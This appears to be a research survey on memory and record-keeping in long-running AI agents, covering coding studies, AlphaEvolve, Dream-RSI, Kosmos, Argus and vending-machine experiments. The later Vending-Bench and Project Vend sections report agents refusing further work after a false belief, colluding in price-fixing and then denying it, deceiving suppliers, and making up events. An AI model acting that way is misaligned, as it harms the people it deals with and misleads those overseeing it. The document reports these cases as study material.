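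Khatri's examination of the near misses is more informative. In one, an agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. This was a poor design choice that no fact about the repository would have prevented. In other cases, the agent simply introduced a bug.

Claude Code did work differently with one file, which contained a warning that the project's full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, the agent ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. Only five tasks came from that project, so the difference could be chance, but the warning plausibly helped because an agent would otherwise discover the delay only by running the suite.

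Studies disagree about whether AGENTS.md files raise or lower the cost of running an agent. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the files cut both average running time and output tokens by about 20%, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that they raised costs by a similar amount. A file could plausibly do either, depending on whether it saves the agent a search or adds extra work. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that it is still unclear which kinds of instruction help and which hinder.

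### Why the tests and the projects can both be right

An agent reads both Anthropic's progress file and an AGENTS.md file at the start of a session. AGENTS.md gives general advice about a project, while the progress file records how far one unfinished job has got. In the controlled tests, each task fitted into one session and began from a codebase that other people had left in order. A progress file would have had nothing to record, because there was no half-built feature to decipher and no list of 160 features still to do.

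Every agent in the tests could read the repository's code, with or without an instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the Git history from their new set of tasks in every condition, so their comparison can't show what the history is worth. They measured the value of adding a description to a project that the agent could already inspect.

That value should be small when the description repeats what is in the code. In the previous section's formula, q (the share of tasks that depend on the stored information) is then close to zero, so even slight distraction can cancel the benefit. The warning about slow tests helped because the agent couldn't easily have learned this on its own. Lin reached much the same conclusion from the browser project, and recommends leaving out what the model already knows how to do and including what is specific to the project, such as how to run its tests.

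Instruction files might also be more useful over longer periods. Salle and colleagues found that compaction tends to lose users' instructions on how to work. If the harness loads those instructions from a file at the start of every session, each new session has them in full. A test that ends before the agent has forgotten anything can't measure this benefit.

Progress files may often be redundant. In the game experiments, deleting an agent's own notes made almost no difference when it had a complete log to search. In software, a good Git history and a set of tests might serve the same purpose as that log. Someone could test this by running Anthropic's November harness several times on the same request, deleting the progress file between sessions in some runs and the Git history in others.

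### What a developer's report can establish

Anyone can download Carlini's compiler and try it. Even without a control run, this one success proves that agents with no memory of their own can produce a program of that size when they share a repository and good tests. The reports are also good evidence about how agents fail. Teams at Anthropic and Cursor separately saw agents announce success too early, and neither team had an obvious reason to invent an embarrassing problem with the models it relied on.

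The reports can't establish how much any one part of an agent's setup contributed. Carlini tried the project with several models, but his agents had lock files, progress notes, a Git history and a large set of tests, and he reports no run that removed just one of these. Single projects also don't give a success rate. Companies that sell coding agents have a reason to publish their most impressive runs, and readers rarely find out how many others failed.

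The choice of project also matters. Lin picked a browser partly because browser behaviour is well specified, and his agents had the official web standards in their repository. Carlini had existing test suites and a trusted compiler to compare against. Most software projects have nothing comparable, so an agent with perfect records of its work could still spend a month building the wrong thing. Wilson says that Anthropic's full harness mainly suits new projects, and that using it on an existing product would take substantial testing and customisation.

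## Scientific and mathematical investigations run by agents

Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with one that already worked, but an investigation has no finished answer to check against, and most of its ideas fail. Besides a way to resume work, an investigator needs a record of what failed and why, results that later steps can build on, and a way to notice that the original question was the wrong one.

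A finished proof or program shows few of the failures behind it. *Argus*, an August 2026 description of a harness for long research projects, gives a formal argument for keeping them. Let P be the full record of a project and Y = g(P) its final product. Anyone who has P can work out Y, and can then make the same decisions as someone who has only Y. For any later task, the lowest achievable expected loss R therefore satisfies

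R(P) ≤ R(Y).

The inequality is strict for some task whenever two histories end in the same product but call for different next steps. Suppose two teams have proved the same bound, and one has also found that the obvious way to improve it fails. Their proofs are identical, but the team that doesn't know about the failure would spend the next week trying that approach.

This assumes that an agent can read the record without difficulty. *Argus* acknowledges that a raw record can be too long or too contradictory to use, which fits the earlier finding that a saved history didn't reliably help agents whose context had been compacted.

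### A database of scored programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions by repeatedly editing programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). For example, a mathematician might want to fit a fixed number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

1. She writes a function that runs a candidate program, checks that no circles overlap and returns the sum of the radii. She also supplies a simple program to start from.
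2. The harness picks a program from its database to improve, picks several others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit.
4. The harness applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. If scoring is slow, it can try easy tests first and drop programs that fail them.
5. The harness stores the new program with its score, and the next round draws on the larger database.

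The harness selects the relevant history for each prompt, so the model needs no memory of its own. The harness also keeps a variety of programs, not just the best, so that the search can return to a different approach when the leading one stalls. On a circle-packing problem of this kind, AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. The program that searched for such methods went through 15 successive edits. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

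Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the "no evolution" version, the model received the same starting program every time and none of its earlier work. In the "no context" version, it received earlier programs but no background material on the problem, such as equations and papers. Both versions did worse than the full system. The researchers call each component's contribution significant, though they show the results only as curves averaged over three runs.

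Among the investigations discussed here, the "no evolution" version is the only test that removes stored results and leaves the model and the scoring in place. The result isn't surprising, because a model that always restarts from the first program would have to make all 15 edits at once. The ablation doesn't show how much history the system needs. A version that kept only its best program would have a better starting point each round but no record of other approaches, and it might do nearly as well.

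AlphaEvolve can use its database to change its method, but people still decide what it looks for and change the question when needed. The user normally writes the scoring function, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to fitness in natural selection. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

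### Replaying an old search

A system like AlphaEvolve usually follows a fixed rule for choosing which attempt to continue. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google and two universities, uses the stored history of a search to improve that rule. It records the search as a tree in which each attempt has a score and a saved copy of its files. A short program called the exploration policy decides which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop.

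After each search, an agent rewrites the policy several times and tests every version on the recorded trees. When a policy selects an attempt to continue, the harness looks up what came next in the real search, without calling the model or running the evaluator again. The best policy then directs the next real search. Zheng and colleagues call this "dreaming", which is also the name of an Anthropic feature that tidies notes rather than testing strategies.

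The researchers compared Dream-RSI with a version that had the same agent, evaluator and budget limits but kept its original policy. Four tasks involved speeding up code for graphics processors. On two of them, both versions reached similar speeds, but the fixed-policy version needed 1.8 and 2.4 times as many attempts. On the other two, Dream-RSI produced code that was 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast with a similar number of attempts. The mathematical results were closer, with Dream-RSI ahead on one task, tied on another and slightly behind on a third.

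On a standard statistical calculation called the Lasso, the solver that Dream-RSI found with Gemini 3.1 Pro took 2,931 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,587 for the fixed policy's solver. This improvement came entirely from a large gain on one of the six datasets, and Dream-RSI's solver was slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the solver Dream-RSI found was faster on five of the six.

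Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* repeats Google's figure that Dream-RSI used up to 162 times fewer agent calls than an existing system, which ran on a different model, gpt-oss-120b. The fixed policy with Gemini 3.1 Pro already needed 93 times fewer calls than that system and found a slightly faster solver, so replay explains little of the gap.

Zheng and colleagues also varied how much history the policies trained on. On one of the graphics tasks, policies tested on all earlier searches reached a performance of 1.90, compared with 1.59 for policies tested only on the latest search. But the first group made 786 agent calls and the second made 430, so the extra calls may have produced some or all of the gain.

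When the researchers instead summarised earlier searches as written advice and added it to the prompt, final performance on the same task fell, both with Dream-RSI and with the fixed policy. A sheet of rules helped a great deal in the household tasks described earlier, but those rules came from expert play on tasks with known solutions. In a search for something new, advice based on past attempts may steer the agent away from ideas it hasn't tried. Zheng and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

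Replay can't show what would have happened on a path that no recorded run took. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) notes this limit in its own method, which needs either a recorded continuation or a new run. In *Dream-COP* (2026), which applies replay to optimisation problems, a request with no recorded continuation returns nothing but still uses up a step. A policy can therefore learn from replay to skip dead ends and stop sooner, but it can't learn that an unexplored branch was worth trying.

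The researchers also used Dream-RSI to improve an agent's harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 72.5% to 80.9%. They skipped the fixed-policy comparison because another full search would have cost over $100,000. The search chose the best harness by its score on the same 89 tasks, so the harness might do less well on new ones.

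### A shared record for hundreds of agent runs

Kosmos, built by the company Edison Scientific, doesn't need a function that can score an answer in seconds, which few scientific questions have. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks in parallel, divided between a data analysis agent and a literature search agent. It adds summaries of the results to a structured record, which the company calls a world model, and uses that record to choose the next cycle's tasks. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

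*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) reports agent runs of up to 12 hours. The average run included 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, in which the agents produced 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

In one run, Kosmos analyzed unpublished data on the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It found that cooling mainly changed the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the original scientists had concluded. Kosmos proposed that the brain was recycling nucleotides, then tested whether the brain was making new ones instead, and rejected that explanation when the expected correlations didn't appear. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't rule it out, because the data showed the amount of each substance at one moment and not how fast it was being made. A record of rejected hypotheses can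 therefore mislead later steps if it leaves out how strong the evidence was.

Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports that the team considered representative, and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined the two. The last figure is rough because, judging from the percentages, it is based on only 19 statements, 11 of which were accurate.

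A later cycle is also most likely to build on interpretations. If each one has a 58% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, three in a row are all correct only about 20% of the time (0.58³). The scientists checked the final reports, not the working record, where errors may be more or less common.

Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months. A separate calculation, which allowed 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, gave 4.1 months. It measures the volume of work, including any analyses a good scientist would have skipped. The groups also reported that valuable findings kept increasing up to the twentieth cycle. Mitchener and colleagues credit the world model, the record the agents share, with keeping such long runs coherent, and the steady increase suggests that Kosmos did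 stay coherent. But more cycles also mean more analyses, which would probably produce more findings even if the agents shared nothing. Running the same number of tasks without the world model would show how much it contributes.

### Letting reviewed results into the record

Argus adds a check before a result enters its working record. An Engineer agent does one round of work in a fresh session, then updates a checkpoint file with the state of the project, the evidence, the open questions and the next step. A Reviewer agent, also in a fresh session, inspects the actual files and output, corrects the checkpoint, and accepts the work, sends it back or declares it blocked. Later sessions start from the corrected file, and a full log remains available.

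*Argus* uses Bayes' rule to show what such a check can achieve. If a share p of proposed results is correct, and the Reviewer accepts a correct result with probability α and an incorrect one with probability β, the share of accepted results that is correct is

αp / (αp + β(1 − p)).

If p = 58%, as for Kosmos's interpretations, and the Reviewer accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of incorrect ones, then 86% of accepted results are correct. Three accepted results in a row are all correct 64% of the time, compared with 20% without review. If the Reviewer misses the same errors as the Engineer and accepts 60% of incorrect results, the 64% falls to 31%. The value of the check depends heavily on β, the share of incorrect results the Reviewer accepts, which is hard to measure when nobody knows the correct answers.

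The Engineer may also review its own low-risk work instead of sending it to the Reviewer. In a test on 731 software repair tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, it did so on 265. The Reviewer sent back work on 43 of the other tasks, and 34 of those 43 later passed the official tests.

Research often requires changing the goal as well as the method, but it is difficult to let agents do this safely. An agent that abandons its goal may have discovered that the goal was impossible, or it may have failed and then found an excuse, and the finished work can look the same in both cases. In Argus, the agent in charge of a project can clarify the goal or send the project back to an earlier stage, but it needs explicit confirmation to change the goal. In one project, the agents repeatedly failed to find a better method. After the project had been sent back seven times, they turned it into a paper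 on the negative results, which they could do only because they had kept those results.

In another project, agents worked on the Erdős–Gyárfás conjecture, which concerns the lengths of loops in networks. Their record contains one approach they disproved and six advances whose proofs the Reviewer accepted.

GPT-5.5 solved about 78% of the software repair tasks in Argus and 59% in GitHub's Copilot, while Argus used 41% more tokens. Argus differs from Copilot in its planning, review and memory, so the gap is little evidence of the effect of any one of them. Token use per task gives a more direct hint about memory. Tasks took 21% fewer input tokens after the record had built up than at the start, but usage rose again when harder tasks arrived. The tasks changed along the way, and the Argus team says it would need to run the same tasks with the record frozen to attribute the savings to stored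 knowledge.

### A search by 950 agents, and a dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, and it can be recognised in DNA by its evenly spaced repeats.

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. While reading raw DNA from a virus, one agent noticed repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them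 and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. People then did laboratory experiments, which showed that the repeats give rise to a series of short RNAs, but the system's function was still unknown.

The search used about 210 million tokens, or an average of 221,000 per agent. That many tokens would fit in a single context window of a current model, so most agents probably had little need for memory across sessions. They still needed tools to read the databases and some way to pass candidates to the next stage. The run seems to have relied more on using many agents than on having each one work for long, so it is weaker evidence about persistent memory than its 21-hour length might suggest.

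Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre had used Claude extensively and shared unpublished material with it. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained the model on users' conversations. It also acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claimed only the discovery of the repeats beside it.

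Mestre questioned whether the discovery was really independent of his own work, but NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used it. How much people guided the search is also debatable. The announcement's phrase "high-level direction" could include choosing which family of enzymes to search, which is already an important decision. The dispute also shows a limit of the agent's literature check, which could find only published work. Even after a perfect check, an agent could report something as new that another laboratory had known about for years.

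### Research tasks at OpenAI

Accounts of single discoveries leave out the searches that found nothing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, instead estimates how often agents succeed at the everyday tasks its researchers give them. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

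Success on the longer tasks is higher than compounding error alone would predict. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, a 46% success rate at three hours would imply about 21% at six hours (0.46²). The estimate of 35% suggests that failures cluster in certain tasks, or that researchers delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching training, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Agents may do better at monitoring because they already have the measurements they need, although monitoring may simply be easier.

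This variation makes the trend hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if agents had only two kinds of work, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%, increasing the easier kind from 10% to 40% of the total would raise overall success from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

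People also planned the investigations that these tasks belong to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier OpenAI report, says that people set the priorities and judged the results, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited all of its central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

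OpenAI's agents have tools and stored state, including Codex's shell and compaction, but the figures can't show how much either contributed to the rise. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between March and October, and better models alone could have produced much of the rise. Running the March model in October's harness on the same tasks would better show how much the harness added.

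## Agents left running: simulated businesses, shared workspaces and always-on assistants

Unlike a research task, which ends when someone accepts the answer, running a shop is ongoing work. The agent must reorder stock before it runs out, remember what it agreed with suppliers, and still be trying to make money in the fifth month. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long run. A small business is a convenient setting for studying drift because every run ends with a bank balance. But *AutoVend* (2026), a test of agents that operate vending machines, warns that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

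### A vending machine run for months

Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, gave agents a simulated vending machine to run in *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It looks up wholesalers, orders stock by email and sets prices. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Software simulates the customers, whose purchases depend on price, weather and day of the week. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

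The model's input included only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it soon excluded the early weeks of the business. To make up for this, the model could save information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled values, and a database that it could search by meaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with cash and inventory worth $2,218 on average over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

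The collapses usually began with the small mistake of trying to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited a few hours or checked the stock again.

Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, then refused to do any more work. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't execute, and did so for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, accused the supplier of keeping the money. It threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually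 with one second's.

A better memory for past events wouldn't obviously have prevented any of this. The agents were wrong about the current state of the business, and they had a tool that would have shown them the current stock. But once an agent had written that the business was dead, it reread that statement in its transcript on every later call, which may have kept the mistake going. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after more than 800 messages. The model corrected itself by rereading an old delivery email, a record it hadn't written, and noticing that the email was dated after the failed attempt to restock.

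Agents also didn't always use their memory tools well. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of it back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason.

### Whether a full window caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their 30,000-token context windows filled up. This table gives the average number of simulated days before each model stopped selling and before its window filled up.

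| Model | Sales stopped | Window full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the paper's abstract says the lack of a clear link suggests that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits. But the low figure is due to one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. The higher correlation doesn't prove that memory limits cause the breakdowns, because an agent that lets many days pass between messages will reach both points later in the simulation. Nine averages are also too few to settle the question.

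The comparison also tests only one way memory could fail. Sonnet continued to sell for 51 days after its window had filled, so a growing prompt can't have stopped it. But once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent keeps losing history for the rest of the run. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after this loss had begun, so forgetting could have contributed to their failures even if long prompts didn't.

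An ablation varied how much recent history GPT-4o mini agents could see. Agents that saw the last 60,000 or 30,000 tokens did worse than agents that saw only 10,000. This fits the evidence on context rot, but it comes from five runs per setting with a weak model whose results varied widely. The agents kept their three databases in every setting and used them about equally, so the experiment doesn't show how much the databases helped.

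In another variation, the researchers removed the daily fee. Sales didn't rise, even though the business should have been easier to run. With no fee to pay, the agent seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day. It had stopped doing much to pursue its goal but hadn't adopted a rival one, so the phrase "goal drift" might be misleading here.

### A full year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

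In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's average balance was about $1,950 lower than Opus 5's, a gap smaller than the ±$2,094 stated for Opus 5.

In the second version, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the first version cut back sharply after about 120 days. Better models probably explain much of this difference, but the second version also changed the notes, the reminders and the scoring, so comparing the two versions can't show how much the new memory tools helped.

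An agent can stick to its purpose for a year and still be fairly mediocre at it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what Astra made. The estimate is a calculation of what a good strategy would earn, so it is informative even if nobody has achieved it. The top models negotiate persistently or find cheaper suppliers, but they evidently still make much less than they could.

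An agent can also pursue its goal too narrowly. The agent is told that only its year-end bank balance counts. In a version with several competing agents, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. The three models Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but they all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

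These agents kept pursuing the stated goal but gave up honesty, which the scoring didn't reward. Grok's policy suggests how stored text could make this worse, because an agent that writes down a dishonest shortcut can reuse it long after the situation that prompted it.

Real customers have been harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems try to make a profit from real businesses they think up themselves. In early December 2026, 15 of these businesses had made 12 sales in total. Ten had sold nothing, and all 15 were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742. Many new businesses lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about how they will end up. But a new website has to find its customers, whereas a simulated vending machine comes with passers-by who buy when the price is right.

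### A real shop, before and after it got better records

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Staff from Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It had a tool for keeping notes, because the full history of the shop would have overflowed its context window.

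The first shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

The discounts are the clearest example of Claudius failing to keep to a decision. An employee asked why it gave 25% off to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, but it also suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius may have lost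 track of its decision, or it may have remembered it and given in to the next customer who asked.

Anthropic then changed the shop in several ways at once.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Customers and orders | General notes | A dedicated database of customers, suppliers and orders |
| Stock | Claudius had to find out what an item had cost | The purchase price always visible |
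| Research | Web search | Web search and a browser |
| New requests | Claudius often quoted a price at once | Instructions to check price and delivery time first |
| Other tools | Email, Slack, price changes | Also reminders, feedback forms and payment links |
| Agents | One | Also a manager and a designer of merchandise |

After these changes, the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin, and Claudius opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks, and the research tools they relied on, among the most effective changes. The checks made prices higher and waiting times longer, but more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which helps employees avoid repeating others' mistakes.

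A sheet of general rules also helped in the household tasks described earlier, and in both cases people had worked out the rules. Showing the purchase price next to each item probably helped for a related reason, since Claudius no longer had to think to look it up before agreeing to a sale.

It is impossible to say how much any of these changes contributed. The shop got two newer models and better prompts during the same period. Anthropic's staff had also spent months trying to talk Claudius into bad deals, and they began to tire of it. Any drop in discounts may therefore have come from fewer requests rather than from the new database.

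### Two agents in one channel

The manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, was there to keep Claudius to its goals. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the two agents reported to each other in their own Slack channel. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the leniency mostly shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

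A shared workspace also gave the agents a new way to waste time. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had been exchanging messages all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated having written 27 notes about their achievements. Without the customers and deliveries that brought new information during the day, each agent probably had little to respond to except the other's enthusiasm. Both also ran on the same model, so they had the same weaknesses. Stronger instructions eventually stopped the habit.

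False information can also enter an agent's records, as it did in the first phase. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff.

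Claudius's notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, at which someone explained that its claim to be human was an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed this explanation on to its customers and went back to running the shop normally. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or what ended it. The false note may have helped Claudius drop the subject by giving it an explanation, but a later session that read the note would have had no reason to doubt it.

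Other people can supply the false information. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. An agent running a shop needs to remember what customers tell it, so it also needs a way to mark which of those claims it has checked.

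### Asleep most of the time

An always-on agent is idle most of the time, though it appears to work continuously. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent wakes, works for a while, saves what it will need later and goes back to sleep. Each stretch of work is called a run.

1. On Monday, a tenant emails to say that a tap is leaking. The harness adds the email to a list of events and marks it as waiting.
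2. A small program takes the event from the list and starts a session. The prompt contains the email, the landlord's standing instructions and the relevant notes from earlier runs.
3. The agent works in the ordinary loop of model calls and tool calls. It finds the plumber the landlord prefers and books a visit for Thursday.
4. It saves a note about the booking and sets a timer for Friday. The session ends, and the agent uses no more tokens until something else happens.
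5. On Friday, the timer adds an event to the list. A new session starts without any of Monday's transcript. The agent reads its note and asks the tenant whether the tap still leaks.

The instructions, the note and the timer preserve the landlord's aim from Monday to Friday, because the model itself doesn't retain it. If the agent doesn't write the note, the timer will still go off on Friday, but the agent will have no record of why it was set. Persistent memory therefore matters more here than in a long coding session, where the agent can at least tell from the files what someone was building.

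Anthropic recommends the list of events, which it calls an inbox, over letting each email or timer start the agent directly. Without it, two emails about the same tap that arrive together might start two runs that book two plumbers, and an event can be lost if the program crashes. An inbox keeps each event and its status in a database, and can recognise duplicates. Besides the inbox, timers and memory, the design has a set of permissions and an "outbox" through which the agent's work reaches the user.

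The wake-and-sleep cycle is old. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in it mostly to newer models, which it says are better at judging what the user wants and when to check in. Cost has also fallen. By Anthropic's own figures, its Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and 40% less on typical workloads. Neither figure covers agents that wake and sleep for months.

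The hours between runs are a good time to tidy an agent's notes. After a year, the landlord's agent might have three telephone numbers for the same plumber, two of them out of date. Anthropic's "dreaming", described in the first section, could remove the old ones. Because it also reviews past sessions, it might catch a made-up event like Claudius's meeting by looking for the conversation that the note describes. A process that read only the notes would be more likely to tidy the false note and keep it.

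### How long people leave agents alone

Most agents in ordinary use stop much sooner than the ones in these experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, each of which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. This cutoff has since fallen somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people came back from holiday with more routine work.

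These figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person is usually nearby, so they provide little evidence about always-on agents. A short turn can also be part of a long project. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that experienced users trusted the agent more, gave it more ambitious work and had a better product. That is plausible, but people also take time to switch to a new model and learn what they can leave to it, which would smooth out a jump.

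Other data also suggest that trust matters. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. With experience, users seem to switch from checking every action to watching for trouble.

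Anthropic also concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate is based on how long a person would need, while the length of a turn is how long the agent runs. A fast agent could finish a five-hour job in a 40-minute turn.

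The length of a turn is hard to interpret because several things can end it. If F is the time at which the agent would finish, Q the time at which it would stop to ask something, and U the time at which the user would step in, the turn lasts

T = min(F, Q, U).

Better memory can change T in either direction. An agent that remembers the landlord's preferred plumber doesn't have to ask, which delays Q and may lengthen the turn. An agent that remembers how to run a project's tests finishes sooner, which makes F earlier and may shorten the turn. A better model can also have both effects. U depends on the user, who may be patient, nervous or busy. An increase in T could therefore come from better memory, a better model or the user, and an improvement in memory could leave T unchanged.

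Anthropic's internal figures are also hard to attribute to a single cause. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. During that time, Anthropic released new models and improved the product, and its employees gained four more months of practice. Anthropic describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product produce together, which is a good reason not to credit any one of them with the trend.

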